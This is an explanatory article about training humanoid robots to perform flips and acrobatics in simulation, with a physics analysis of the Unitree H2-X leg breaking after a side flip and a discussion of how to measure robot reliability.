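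Software can reconstruct a moving body from video, but it often gets jumps wrong. The body floats at the top instead of falling, or the feet sink into the floor on landing. Lei and colleagues corrected the descent with the formula for a falling object:

height = height at the top − ½ × g × time²

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. The body must be about 5 cm below its highest point a tenth of a second after reaching it, and 44 cm below it after three tenths. A person still had to mark the moment of contact by hand where it was ambiguous.

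The engineers then fit the movement to the robot, a step called retargeting. A robot's limbs have different proportions from a person's, so its feet may slide where the person's feet stood still. *Fast Motion Retargeting Pipeline for Scalable Humanoid Robot Learning* (2026) describes a physics calculation that removes this sliding. Controllers trained on the corrected movements missed the intended body positions by 87 mm on average, compared with 103 mm without the correction.

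The result is a reference motion, which lists the pose the robot should have at each moment but not the forces needed to produce it. Lei and colleagues point out that a person and a robot need very different knee torques for the same backflip. The robot therefore can't simply replay the recording and has to learn the forces in training.

### The tracking reward

Training takes place in simulation, where a fall damages no hardware and thousands of virtual robots can practise at once. Lei and colleagues used 8,192. The controller is a neural network that receives measurements of the robot's body and produces commands for its joints. At first, the commands are close to random and the robot falls over. Software scores the result of each command, and reinforcement learning adjusts the network so that it produces high-scoring commands more often. *DeepMimic* (2018) popularised this approach for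 animated characters, and robotics researchers later adapted it.

A typical reward comes from Liao, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *BeyondMimic*, a method from Berkeley and Stanford that both *OmniXtreme* and *KungfuAthleteBot* build on:

reward = exp(−mean squared error ÷ σ²)

The error is the distance between where the robot's body parts are and where the reference motion puts them. The constant σ sets how quickly the reward falls as that distance grows. The *OmniXtreme* team set it to 0.3 metres for body positions, which gives these rewards:

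| Distance of every body part from its target | Reward |
|---|---|
| 0 cm | 1.00 |
| 10 cm | 0.89 |
| 30 cm | 0.37 |
| 60 cm | 0.02 |

A small error reduces the reward only slightly, so the robot can deviate a little to save its balance. When the error is large, the robot gets almost no reward to learn from, and continuing the attempt wastes time. In *OmniXtreme*, an attempt ends when the torso, a hand or a foot is more than 25 cm too high or too low.

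The full reward includes similar terms for the orientation and speed of the body parts. It also penalizes jerky commands, joints that reach their limits, and unwanted contact.

A flip may take only a second of a three-minute routine. If every attempt started at a random point, the robot would mostly practise the easy parts. Liao and colleagues therefore start more attempts shortly before the moments where the robot tends to fail. With this adjustment, the robot could complete each of three long routines after 8,000 to 10,000 training rounds. Without it, the robot still failed them after 30,000 rounds, at a cartwheel, a jumping spin and a balance.

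The same trick can backfire with movements taken from video. Lei and colleagues found that training kept restarting the robot in mid-air poses it could not physically have reached. They instead started more attempts from calmer moments before and after the jump, and allowed large errors early in training before gradually tightening the limits. On a 360-degree side flip, training with strict limits from the start got stuck at a total reward of 7.8, while tightening them gradually reached 54.6.

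### From command to joint torque

The trained controller usually sets a target angle for each joint 50 times a second. A simple control law converts the target into a torque:

torque = stiffness × position error − damping × joint speed

The position error is the target angle minus the current angle, in radians (one radian is about 57 degrees). The stiffness term pulls the joint towards its target like a spring, and the damping term slows the joint's movement.

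The motor data in *OmniXtreme* give the knee of Unitree's smaller G1 a stiffness of about 99 N·m per radian and a damping of about 6.3 N·m for each radian per second. Suppose the robot is taking off for a flip. Its knee is 0.5 radians short of the target and straightening at 4 radians per second:

torque = 99 × 0.5 − 6.3 × 4 = 49.5 − 25.2 = 24.3 N·m

On landing, the impact forces the knee to bend, so the joint speed becomes negative. If the knee is now 0.6 radians short of its target and bending at 8 radians per second, the two terms add up:

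torque = 99 × 0.6 − 6.3 × (−8) = 59.4 + 50.4 = 109.8 N·m

The position error is only a fifth larger than at take-off, but the torque is four and a half times as high.

Stiffer joints would follow the target angles more closely, but they would also amplify sensor noise and absorb impacts poorly, so Liao and colleagues chose a fairly low stiffness. To produce enough torque with soft joints, the controller often has to set a target well beyond the angle it needs.

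### Varying the simulated world

A controller trained on only one simulated floor may depend on that floor's grip. To prevent this, engineers change the simulation from one attempt to the next, a technique called domain randomisation. *OmniXtreme* varied the friction of the ground, delayed commands by up to 15 milliseconds, shifted the robot's centre of mass by up to 5 cm, and pushed the robot every one to three seconds. Lei and colleagues also varied the robot's mass between 0.6 and 1.1 times its normal value and increased gravity by up to 44 percent.

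Researchers disagree about how much variation is useful. Liao and colleagues added pushes but otherwise varied only the friction, the joint calibration and the torso's centre of mass. They attribute their good results on the real robot partly to this restraint, since too much variation can make movements worse. The *OmniXtreme* team used moderate variation while the controller learned the moves, then widened many of the ranges by up to half while training a second, smaller network to correct the controller's commands. The two groups tested different sets of movements, so their results don't show which approach is better.

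Engineers can then copy the network to the robot's computer, often without any further training. *What Matters in Humanoid General Motion Tracking?* (2026) reports such a test on a G1. The robot kept or recovered its balance when people pushed and dragged it, and it could squat on a soft mattress though the simulation had not included one. Walking steadily on the mattress would have taken more training.

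### Results in simulation and on real robots

Three recent studies tested fast movements on Unitree's G1:

| Study | Movements | Success in simulation | Tests on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liao and colleagues, *BeyondMimic* | 25 long LAFAN1 recordings | All 25 completed | 29 difficult clips; no overall success rate |
| *OmniXtreme* | LAFAN1 and about 60 extreme movements | 98.5% overall, 95.6% on the extreme ones | 143 of 157 attempts at 24 movements (91.1%) |
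| Lei and colleagues, *KungfuAthleteBot* | Seven difficult martial-arts movements | 42 of 42 attempts | Tai chi and recovery from falls; no success rate for flips |

In the *BeyondMimic* tests, the robot performed two cartwheels in a row and jumps with a full turn. It also repeated a side kick five times in succession. Liao and colleagues mention occasional failures when the robot lost track of its position, but don't say how often these happened.

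*OmniXtreme* has the most useful hardware figures because it counts attempts. An attempt counted as successful if nobody had to intervene and no safety function stopped the robot. One controller performed all 24 movements, whereas many earlier systems needed a separate controller for each.

| Type of movement | Successful attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Flips | 53 of 55 | 96.4% |
| Martial arts | 28 of 30 | 93.3% |
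| Handsprings | 31 of 35 | 88.6% |
| Breakdance | 19 of 22 | 86.4% |
| Acrobatics | 12 of 15 | 80.0% |

The "flips" include a forward roll and a backward roll on the ground, so the 96.4 percent figure may overstate success at flips in the air. Practice also mattered more than difficulty. In simulation, the same controller succeeded on 89.5 percent of movements it had never practised, a lower rate than on the extreme movements it had practised, even though most of the unpractised movements were walking, turning and simple dancing.

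The seven movements in Lei and colleagues' study include a backflip and a 360-degree side flip. They compared their method with three systems designed to follow many different movements. Two failed every attempt, and the third succeeded only on some of the steadier movements. The comparison favours the new method because it was trained on these movements. A real G1 running their controller was knocked down during a five-minute tai chi routine, got up in about 0.7 seconds and resumed the routine. Lei and colleagues caution that getting up so quickly increases wear and the risk to people nearby.

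A robot can also avoid falling by not really doing the move. In *Sample, Simulate, Select* (2026), a G1 performed 177 movements generated from text and selected in simulation. It finished every one on its feet, with almost the same average joint error as in simulation, but it never left the ground in 15 of the 19 jumping clips.

None of these success rates applies directly to the H2-X. At 65 kg it would weigh nearly twice as much as the 35 kg G1, and its motors are different.

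### Where simulation and reality differ

The **simulation-to-reality gap** is the difference between how a controller performs in simulation and on the physical robot. Motors are a major cause of this gap in fast moves, because a simple simulation limits a motor's torque to a fixed maximum, while a real motor loses torque at high speed. According to the *OmniXtreme* data, the G1's knee can drive with up to 111 N·m of torque at speeds below 14.5 radians per second. At 18.6 radians per second, the limit is half that, and friction reduces it further to about 49 N·m. A simulation that ignored these losses would give the controller more than twice the torque the real knee could deliver at that speed.

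*PROOF* (2026) describes the same problem with Unitree's four-legged Go2. The robot's stated maximum joint torque is 45 N·m, but a controller trained with that value performed poorly on the real Go2 during aggressive movements. Lowering the simulated limit to 30 N·m improved performance substantially.

Delay is another cause, because the sensors, computer and motors all take time to do their work. A robot that spins once in 0.6 seconds turns 24 degrees in 40 milliseconds, so a command based on old measurements can arrive too late. *SONIC-K1* (2026), a study of a small humanoid from the Chinese company Booster, measured the effect in simulation. With realistic motor limits and sensor noise, raising the delay from 20 to 40 milliseconds cut the success rate from 95.5 to 76.7 percent. An improved version reached 96.6 percent at 40 milliseconds after training with random delays and realistic torque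 limits.

Contact with the ground is hard to simulate because a foot can slip or bounce within a few hundredths of a second. It also puts a sudden load on the motors. In the landing example above, the knee has to absorb about 880 watts (110 N·m × 8 radians per second). *OmniXtreme* penalised the controller whenever a knee had to absorb more than 150 watts. Under its formula, the controller would lose about 21 points at that moment, while perfect tracking could earn only 5. Training therefore strongly favours softer landings, even if they follow the recording less exactly.

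Most of the remaining *OmniXtreme* failures on the real robot happened during hard landings, when the motors drew too much current or power, or the battery voltage dropped, and this triggered a protective function. The same movements worked reliably in simulation, and the team doesn't attribute the failures to poor tracking or lost balance. The H2-X also failed while landing a side flip, but that failure may have had a different cause.

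As the robot wears, it behaves less like its simulation. Gears loosen, and a joint's measured angle can drift from its true angle. With legs as long as the H2's, an error of 0.01 radians at the hip moves the foot by about 1 cm. Training can include errors of this size, but it can't prepare the controller for every fault.

Researchers can also measure how a real robot's behaviour differs from the simulation and train a correction for it. *ASAP* (2025) did this for agile humanoid movements. Liao and colleagues object that the method needs a new correction for each movement. They also note that *KungfuBot*, another 2025 method, worked well only for single short movements.

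### Why a flip requires no understanding of the scene

A motion-tracking controller can do a flip without any information about the room. In *BeyondMimic*, the controller receives the reference motion, the position and speed of the joints, the movement of the body and its own previous command. It receives no camera images, so someone who steps into the robot's path has no effect on the inputs until the robot hits that person.

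In the January video of the H2, Wang was visibly startled and stepped back as the robot approached in a running flying kick, Ngo reports. Unitree may have added a system that detects people, but the robot could have done the kick without one.

Engineers can connect perception to a controller. The Go2 in the *PROOF* tests used a depth camera to leap over gaps and climb onto platforms. *BeyondMimic* includes a second type of controller that can steer around obstacles, although in the tests an external motion-capture system supplied information about the surroundings. Both tasks require only information about where things are, but a robot guarding someone would also have to recognise a threat.

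It would also have to choose a suitable movement quickly. In his August speech, Wang said that Unitree trains many of its routine demonstrations in advance. He also showed a system that creates new movements from spoken instructions. The system recognises the speech, generates a movement in the cloud and checks it before sending it to the robot. This process takes several seconds.

### Wang's speech and his forecast

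In his speech in Hangzhou on 22 October, the day the H2-X fell, Wang said the main obstacle is matching the inputs and outputs of AI models to the real robot. The robot may not accurately carry out a model's command. When it touches an object, both its sensor readings and its movements may be off, as Guancha reported. 第一财经's *王兴兴再谈“AI信仰”* (2026) quotes him as saying that models can already plan and navigate, but that what happens after physical contact remains unsolved.

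He had explained the problem in more detail in August. A language model reads and writes digital text without loss, while every measurement and movement a robot makes introduces some error. The robot may reach towards an object correctly and then miss it by a few millimetres. With enough training, its success rate in a familiar setting can approach 100 percent, but it drops sharply when the object or the surroundings change slightly.

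Motion tracking avoids part of this difficulty because the movement is set in advance and the robot mostly has to control its own body. Flips are therefore weak evidence that a robot will soon be able to tidy a room, an example Wang used in his CCTV interview.

Under Wang's definition of the "ChatGPT moment", a robot need only manage its 80 percent of tasks in 80 percent of unfamiliar settings. Even there, it could still fail one task in five. His estimate of when this will happen became shorter during the autumn:

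| Occasion in 2026 | Wang's forecast |
|---|---|
| Speech, 20 August | Two to three years at best, five to ten at the slowest |
| Industry fair, mid-October | Possibly within one or two years |
| Speech, 22 October | Most likely one to two years, or two to three |
| CCTV interview, 22 October | Next year at the earliest, about five years at the latest |

Wang's main reason for optimism was progress in general AI models. In China Daily's *Unitree chief says humanoid AI's 'ChatGPT moment' arriving in 1-2 yrs* (2026), he said that GPT-6 had given good results when Unitree tested it on various robots, and that GPT-7, which he expected in 2027, might completely solve the current bottlenecks. He gave no success rates for the GPT-6 tests. He has direct experience with the robots, but he also runs a listed company that would benefit if customers and investors shared his optimism.

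At a business summit in November, Wang said the hardest problem was getting robots to work in different settings without retraining, though he thought a breakthrough was near. A breakthrough would put more pressure on manufacturing, reliability, repairs and computing power, as 通信世界's *王兴兴谈机器人产业如何走得更远* (2026) reports. Robots would still take time to spread. Speaking about AI in general, Wang said a new technology takes five to ten years to reach everyone, according to 证券时报's *宇树科技王兴兴：AI模型的输入输出和真实机器人的对齐是具身智能迈过ChatGPT时刻最核心挑战* (2026).

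Chen Jie, vice-president of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, sounded more cautious at the October industry fair. Chen said much remained to be learned about how AI can advance engineering, including its practical use in different settings. Chen was speaking about engineering as a whole and gave no date for humanoids, so the remarks suggest slower progress but don't directly contradict Wang's forecast.

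## The fall on 22 October and the lost lower leg

The H2-X that fell in Hangzhou was attempting a side flip, a sideways somersault in which the hands don't touch the floor. Unitree has not explained what went wrong. Footage shows the order of events fairly well, and basic physics helps to judge the causes the Chinese press has suggested.

### What the footage shows

According to Guancha's description of the footage, a white robot demonstrating kung fu moves on a black floor mat landed from a side flip, couldn't steady itself and toppled to one side. A lower leg then came off at the joint and dropped onto the mat. *宇树机器人侧空翻表演甩断腿，前一天刚演示踢凹车门* (Bianews, 2026), a report from a Chinese technology news site, describes the same sequence. TechWeb adds that it was the right lower leg and that the mat was a cushioning one.

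The sparks are less certain. TechWeb says that other reports, which it doesn't name, describe what looked like sparks at the knee as the robot hit the ground. Neither Guancha nor Bianews mentions any. Even if the sparks were real, they would be weak evidence of the cause, because a torn power cable or metal scraping on metal could produce them.

In all three accounts, the robot lost its balance before it lost its lower leg. That suggests the fall broke the leg, but the right knee may have cracked on landing and buckled, toppling the robot, while the cables held the lower leg in place for another moment. A slow-motion view of the knee just after landing could help settle this. The reports omit how high the robot jumped, which foot landed first and which side it fell on.

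Bianews reports that Unitree had promoted the H2-X as resistant to falls and impacts, but doesn't say where the company said this. As of early December 2026, Unitree seems to have published no explanation.

### The force of a landing

A falling robot gains energy in proportion to its weight and the height of the drop:

energy = mass × g × height

The landing has to absorb that energy over the distance in which the body comes to a stop. While it is stopping, the ground must also carry the robot's weight:

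average force = energy ÷ stopping distance + weight

If the centre of mass of a 70 kg robot, as heavy as the standard H2, drops half a metre before its feet touch the ground, the robot lands at 3.1 metres per second with 343 joules of kinetic energy. If its legs give by 10 cm, the average force is 343 ÷ 0.1 + 687 (its weight in newtons), or about 4,100 newtons, six times the robot's weight. At the 65 kg that CCTV reported for the H2-X, the force would be 7 percent lower.

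The stopping distance matters as much as the height:

| Stopping distance | Average force after a 0.5 m drop | Average force after a 4 m drop |
|---|---|---|
| 5 cm, with stiff legs | 7.6 kN | 55.6 kN |
| 10 cm | 4.1 kN | 28.2 kN |
| 30 cm, with a deep knee bend | 1.8 kN | 9.8 kN |
| 60 cm, with folding legs and a roll | 1.3 kN | 5.3 kN |

These are averages, and the peak is higher. If the legs behave like a simple spring, the peak is twice the average, so the force in the half-metre drop with a 10 cm stop reaches about 8.2 kN. The stop takes about 0.06 seconds. A controller that updates its targets 50 times a second can send only about three new commands in that time, so the robot must have its legs in a suitable position before it lands.

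The H2-X then toppled over and hit the ground a second time. If the centre of mass of a 70 kg robot sinks from 0.9 metres to 0.2 metres as it falls on its side, the fall releases about 480 joules, more than the half-metre drop. The robot may also have no bending knee to absorb that energy. A hard casing stops within millimetres when it hits a hard floor, which makes the force greater.

In *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the peak force of an impact by dropping a 5 kg weight from one metre, which gives it only 49 joules. Without padding, the peak force was 86.8 kN. A 6 mm layer of a material that stiffens on impact reduced it to 25.8 kN, and a 12 mm layer to 11.2 kN.

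### Mats, rolls and the 4-metre jump

A mat softens a landing by increasing the stopping distance. If it compresses by 5 cm under a robot whose legs give by 10 cm, the average force after a half-metre drop falls from 4.1 to 3.0 kN. A thin, firm exhibition mat compresses much less, but a foot can sink unevenly into a thick, soft one and tilt. A mat with good grip keeps the foot from sliding, which helps balance but raises the sideways load on the leg if the body is still moving.

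Landing the 4-metre jump in the launch video needs much more than a mat of this kind. A 70 kg robot would land at about 8.9 metres per second (32 km/h) with 2.7 kilojoules of energy, eight times as much as in the half-metre drop. The energy a joint can absorb is its torque multiplied by the angle it turns through, in radians. With both knees resisting at the H2's maximum of 360 N·m, each would have to bend by about 219 degrees to absorb it all, which is impossible, so other joints or other parts of the body had to absorb a large share of the energy.

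That is why the roll in 东方财富网's account is important. Xinhua and Guancha call it a forward roll, while Global Times, TechWeb and Bianews mention a flip off the platform. The robot may have done both, but a flip in the air would not have softened the landing.

In a forward roll, the legs fold first, and then the arms, shoulders and back touch the ground in turn while the robot keeps moving forwards. Its centre of mass sinks for longer than in a squat, no single joint takes the whole load, and the robot doesn't have to balance on its feet straight away. With a stopping distance of 60 cm, the average force after a 4-metre drop is 5.3 kN, only about 30 percent more than after a half-metre drop with a 10 cm stopping distance.

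A robot could survive the jump in the video and still break after a much lower side flip. To finish a flip standing, the robot has to stop its body with its feet. If one foot lands first, that leg may have to take most of the force alone, and any remaining rotation pushes the robot sideways.

### Why a sideways load is hard on the knee

A robot's knee is usually a hinge. The H1-2's knee has only one axis, according to Unitree's specification sheet (宇树科技, 2026). The H2's knee is probably built the same way.

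When a landing bends the knee in its normal direction, the leg folds against the motor's resistance, which keeps the force within limits. But the knee can't bend sideways, so when the body moves sideways over a foot that is stuck to the mat, the knee's bearings, pins and screws must take the load. Someone who hangs on a door handle may tear the hinges out of the frame for the same reason.

The length of the lower leg makes the problem worse. Suppose the mat pushes the foot sideways with 1,000 newtons, about a quarter of the average landing force in the example. If the lower leg is 0.52 metres long, half the H2's total leg length, the knee has to withstand:

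1,000 × 0.52 = 520 N·m

That is well above the 360 N·m the motor can produce, and the motor can't resist this load because it turns the joint around a different axis. If the two bearings on either side of the knee are 6 cm apart, each must withstand about 8.7 kN, in opposite directions. The hip and ankle can tilt sideways to relieve some of this load, but only if the controller moves them in time.

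The same thing can happen when the robot lands on its side. If the lower leg hits the mat first or gets trapped under the body, the weight of the trunk bends the knee sideways. Wang, Zhang and colleagues simulated 1,300 falls from pushes, power failures, collisions and slips, and compared the results with damage on scrapped robots. Most of the damage was on the sides of the body, and stress was high near the large joints that stick out and hit the ground early.

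### The suggested causes

TechWeb lists three possible causes, which it attributes to unnamed media reports and technical analyses. Nobody outside Unitree appears to have examined the robot, so all three are conjecture, as are the further possibilities below. Any explanation also has to account for both the robot's loss of balance and the detached leg, which may have had separate causes.

**An overloaded pin after a sensing delay.** According to this explanation, the landing produced several thousand newtons, the sensor readings arrived a few milliseconds late, and a metal pin in the leg joint sheared off. The calculation above shows that the force is realistic, but the delay is a weaker explanation. A robot falling at 3.1 metres per second moves 1.6 cm in 5 milliseconds. Even if the leg offered no resistance during that time, the average force in the 10 cm stop would rise only from 4.1 to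 about 4.9 kN. Training also commonly prepares controllers for longer delays, such as the 15 milliseconds in *OmniXtreme*.

The pin would probably have survived a straight landing too. A sound steel pin 10 mm thick, with an assumed shear strength of 400 newtons per square millimetre, can hold about 31 kN. A 4 mm pin can hold only 5 kN, but that would be surprisingly thin for the main knee pin of a 70 kg robot. The screws that fasten the joint to the leg are a likelier weak point, because a sideways load can pull hard on a few of them at once. A freshly sheared pin would support the first half of this explanation. The second half would require the robot's log to show delayed sensor readings just before the landing.

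TechWeb suggests that Unitree probably used light materials such as carbon fibre to make flips possible, and that these leave little margin when a load is higher than expected. Unitree doesn't list carbon fibre among the H2's main materials, but the H2-X could use different ones. A thin aluminium part can also have too little margin.

The reserve of strength a part needs depends on how hard the robot can land. A part built 50% stronger than the 4.1 kN landing requires would break at about 6.2 kN. The robot reaches that force if its legs give by 6 cm instead of 10, so a slightly stiff landing could use up the entire reserve. The location of the break would be good evidence of what failed. The reports place the separation at the joint, which makes it slightly less likely that a tube snapped in the middle of the lower leg. However, a metal fitting can also pull out of a carbon tube close to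 the joint.

The third explanation starts from the kick that dented a car door in the video. TechWeb correctly points out that 360 N·m of joint torque doesn't give a robot an equal ability to absorb impacts, so the video was a poor guide to how the robot would land. The robot controls the timing and direction of a kick, and the door's thin metal softens the blow by bending. When the robot lands, the timing and direction depend on how the flip went, and it has to absorb most of the impact itself.

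Still, the knees should be strong enough for a clean landing. At full torque, two knees would each have to bend about 27 degrees to absorb the 343 joules of a half-metre drop, and one knee alone would have to bend about 55 degrees. Weak braking is therefore a likely cause only if the robot landed badly or fell from a greater height. A log recording the knee at maximum torque and then at the end of its range would support this explanation.

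TechWeb also links the accident to Wang Xingxing's remarks that day about matching AI models to real robots. The link is loose, because Wang was speaking mainly about contact with objects, not rehearsed flips. The gap between simulation and reality could still have caused the bad landing, but his remarks aren't evidence that it did.

A protective shutdown could explain the fall, though not the detached leg. If a hard landing triggered a protective function, as in most of the *OmniXtreme* failures, a leg may have lost power and folded when the robot needed its support. The robot's log would record such a shutdown.

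**Earlier damage.** The robot had probably rehearsed the flip before the show, and each hard landing can enlarge a small crack or loosen a screw. Wang, Zhang and colleagues dropped joint modules from one metre onto concrete. Unpadded modules consistently failed after around twenty drops, with jammed gears or deformed parts. In their tests, a complete 42 kg humanoid without padding suffered severe damage, including cracked housings and broken actuators, after one or two dynamic falls, such as sideways slips.

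A robot in perfect condition could have broken its leg in a single sideways fall, but earlier damage would have made a break more likely. Examining the broken surface under a microscope could help show whether there was earlier damage, because a crack that grows over many loads often leaves fine bands that a sudden overload doesn't. Repair records and rehearsal footage would also help, as would knowing whether this was the same robot that kicked cars and jumped off a platform for the video.

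The lower leg may have been designed to detach to protect the knee motor. Engineers sometimes build in a weak link that gives way before something more expensive breaks, much as a ski binding releases to protect the skier's leg. There is no sign that Unitree designed the H2-X this way, and the company would have had an obvious reason to mention it once the footage spread. Sparks, if there were any, would also count against this explanation, because a well-designed release would disconnect the power cleanly. An undamaged coupling that snaps back into place would quickly prove that the leg was designed to detach.

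A sideways overload of the knee, possibly in a joint that was already worn, best fits the reported sequence. It requires no unusual delay or material. But the reports don't establish that the knee took a sideways load, and a broken part from the joint would be better evidence than any of these calculations.

### Teaching humanoids to fall

Motion-tracking training cuts off attempts that go badly wrong, so a controller trained only to reproduce a flip gets almost no practice at handling a failed one. Researchers have therefore begun to train separate controllers for falling.

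*SafeFall* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system designed to limit damage when Unitree's G1 falls. A small network monitors the robot's posture and joint movements and predicts when a fall has become unavoidable. A second controller then takes over. Its training penalises large forces on the body and joints, and most of all any contact with the head or hands. In a sideways fall, the robot turns its upper body to land on its sturdy trunk and cushions the impact with its arms. In most falls, it also pulls in its legs to lower the hips first.

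The team simulated more than 5,000 falls and recorded the peak load in each. The table gives the averages:

| What the robot does as it falls | Contact force | Force inside a joint | Joint torque | Contact with head or hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps trying to walk | 4.0 kN | 4.1 kN | 613 N·m | 99% |
| Lets its joints yield softly | 3.1 kN | 2.8 kN | 304 N·m | 56% |
| Uses the trained fall | 1.3 kN | 1.4 kN | 132 N·m | 0.7% |

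Meng and colleagues report that their method cut peak contact force by 68.3 percent and peak joint torque by 78.4 percent compared with a robot that keeps trying to walk. Compared with a robot that lets its joints yield softly, which is a more sensible precaution, the reductions are still large, at about 59 and 57 percent.

On a real G1, the team measured impulse, which is force multiplied by the time it acts. The highest impulse over a tenth of a second was 286 newton-seconds, 22.1 percent lower than the 367 measured with yielding joints. The reduction in impulse should be smaller than the reduction in peak force, because the ground has to stop nearly the same momentum in a gentle fall as in a hard one, and a gentle fall mainly spreads the force over a longer time. The result is consistent with the simulation but doesn't confirm its much larger reductions in peak force.

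The method would need some changes for the H2-X. Meng and colleagues tested falls during walking and running on mostly flat ground, with an average warning of about 0.4 seconds before impact. A robot drops half a metre in 0.32 seconds, so a failed flip may leave less time, although the controller would get a second chance to respond as the robot topples after a bad landing. The training also weighted damage to the head and hands a thousand times as heavily as damage to the lower legs, so an H2-X trained the same way might protect its cameras but still lose a leg.

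*Robot Crash Course* (2025), a Disney Research study by Strauch, Müller and colleagues, presents a method that lets the user choose which parts of a robot to protect and the pose in which it ends up. In simulation, a robot trained this way fell more softly than one with limp, lightly damped or rigid joints. When the team marked a battery on the robot's back as especially fragile, the minimum force on the battery in the worst 5 percent of falls dropped from 3,322 to 811 newtons, a reduction of 76 percent, but the robot reached its chosen pose less accurately.

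The researchers repeatedly knocked the real Disney robot off balance with a stick, and it had no noticeable damage after the tests. But it is only 84 cm tall and weighs 16.2 kg, about a quarter as much as the H2-X. Its falls release far less energy because it is lighter and its centre of mass drops a shorter distance.

Padding can be combined with such training. Wang, Zhang and colleagues fitted protective pads to the joints and body of a 42 kg humanoid, which then fell more than thirty times in a row without visible damage. It also survived drops from 3 metres and a simulated power failure during a forward flip. The pads reduced the typical pressure on impact by about 42 percent without restricting the robot's movement. Several of the researchers work for the robot's manufacturer, EngineAI. The team has not yet tested how well the material ages.

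The study closest to the accident in Hangzhou appeared the same month. In *Continue, Abort, or Fall*, Ju, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Oli, a humanoid from the Chinese company LimX Dynamics, to finish a side flip, abandon it and land on its feet, or fall in a way that protects its head and hands. At every control step, the software estimates whether the flip can still succeed. If not, it checks whether the robot can still land on its feet, and it chooses the protective fall only if neither is possible.

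The middle option is the main advance over *SafeFall*. At the speed of a flip, even a well-trained fall can cause serious damage, so it is better to avoid falling whenever the feet can still take the landing. Ju and colleagues first tested each controller separately on a simulated G1 doing a forward flip, with increasingly strong disturbances:

| Result in simulation | Normal disturbances | Doubled | Quadrupled |
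|---|---|---|---|
| Flip controller completes the flip | 100% | 86% | 15% |
| Flip controller lets the head hit something | 0% | 8% | 62% |
| Abort controller ends upright | 100% | 89% | 62% |
| Protective fall keeps the head clear | 100% | 98% | 96% |

The flip controller performs perfectly under normal conditions but very badly under strong disturbances, while the performance of the other two drops much less. Ju and colleagues also tested the complete system on the real Oli with side flips. They limited false alarms to 1 percent of stable attempts, since a robot that abandons good flips would be of little use on stage.

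Unitree has not disclosed whether the H2-X has a controller of this kind. If the robot had one in Hangzhou, it did not prevent the fall or the loss of the lower leg.

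## What an edited video and one live failure can prove

The launch video and the fall in Hangzhou are consistent with each other. The video is evidence of capability, because it shows that the robot did each move at least once. It doesn't show **reliability**, which is the share of attempts that succeed under given conditions. Similarly, a clip of a footballer scoring from the halfway line shows that the player can kick a ball that far, but not how many other shots missed.

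### What retakes hide

If a film crew can repeat a stunt as often as it likes, the number of attempts it needs for one good take depends only on the success rate:

average number of attempts = 1 ÷ success rate

A move that succeeds one time in five takes five attempts on average to succeed once. The chance of ten failures in a row is about 11 percent (0.8^10). In front of an audience, the same move would fail four times out of five.

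The launch video has eight scenes. The table assumes that all eight have the same success rate and that one attempt doesn't affect the next.

| Success rate per attempt | Average attempts needed to film all eight scenes | Chance of performing all eight live without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 8.1 | 92% |
| 90% | 8.9 | 43% |
| 50% | 16 | 0.4% |
| 20% | 40 | about 1 in 390,000 |

The finished film could look the same in all four cases.

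Failed takes can damage the robot, which limits retakes in practice. At a success rate of one in five, the crew would have had an average of four bad landings from the 4-metre platform for each good one. The H2-X broke in a much lower fall, so its success rate for the platform jump was probably higher, or else Unitree used spare robots or a safety rope in rehearsal.

### How many clean runs a claim needs

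Suppose a robot completes n attempts without a single failure. If its true failure rate is f and the attempts are independent, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − f)ⁿ. Statisticians usually rule out a failure rate once that chance drops to 5 percent:

(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives f ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very close to −3. Thirty clean flips would show with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 10 percent. Showing that it is under 1 percent takes about 300 clean flips, and showing that it is under 0.1 percent takes about 3,000. If the robot fails once, showing a rate under 1 percent takes about 475 attempts.

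The formula also assumes that the attempts are alike, so three hundred flips by a new robot on the same mat would reveal little about a worn robot on wet pavement.

For the H2-X's live side flips, there is one known failure and an unknown number of attempts. Even if Unitree disclosed the number, a wide range of failure rates would remain possible:

| Live attempts, including the failed one | Failure rates that fit one failure (95% confidence) |
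|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% to 100% |
| 5 | 0.5% to 72% |
| 20 | 0.1% to 25% |
| 100 | 0.03% to 5.4% |

If the robot made only one live attempt, the fall is some evidence of poor reliability, since a robot that fails half the time is fifty times as likely to fail that attempt as one that fails 1 percent of the time. If it made fifty attempts and only one failed, the record is evidence against poor reliability. A robot with a 1 percent failure rate would fail exactly once in fifty attempts about 31 percent of the time, while one that fails half the time would almost never fail so few times. Successful attempts may also be missing from the record, because people share footage of a robot losing a leg far more readily than footage of an ordinary landing.

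The G1 succeeded in 53 of 55 flips in the *OmniXtreme* tests, which gives a rough idea of what to expect from a good controller. Its failure rate was 3.6 percent, though the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 12.5 percent. At 3.6 percent, a show with ten flips would have a 31 percent chance of at least one failure.

### What a maker could publish

Unitree could settle the question with a short test report. Before testing, its engineers would have to define what counts as an attempt and what counts as a failure, and afterwards they would have to report every attempt. Four kinds of information matter most:

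| Information | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Number of attempts and successes | Gives the success rate and shows how uncertain it is |
| Conditions, such as the floor, lighting, battery charge and number of robots | The rate applies only to similar conditions |
| Interventions by staff | A robot that someone catches, steers or restarts has not succeeded alone |
| Mean time between failures | Suits continuous work, such as patrolling, that has no separate attempts |

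**Mean time between failures** is the total operating time divided by the number of failures. A robot that fails ten times in 1,000 hours averages 100 hours between failures. If failures are equally likely at any moment, that robot has about an 8 percent chance of failing during an eight-hour shift. To support a claim of 100 hours with 95 percent confidence, the maker would need about 300 hours of operation without a failure.

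Makers seldom publish such figures. Tesla has released no cycle times, error rates or throughput for the factory tasks of its Optimus humanoid, according to IIoT World. The American company Figure has disclosed more about its Figure 02, which worked at a BMW plant in South Carolina for 11 months. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* says the robot ran for over 1,250 hours and loaded more than 90,000 parts, or roughly 72 an hour. That is real work over a long period, but calculating a failure rate would also require the number of dropped parts and human interventions.

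A test designed by outsiders can be more informative. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes one in which AI language models control a simulated G1. Each model practises a task five times, keeps only its notes and code, and then attempts the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. This measures how well the models cope with unfamiliar surroundings, but ten scenes are few. Even a perfect score on one task would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 26 percent.

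### Falls and finishes at public events

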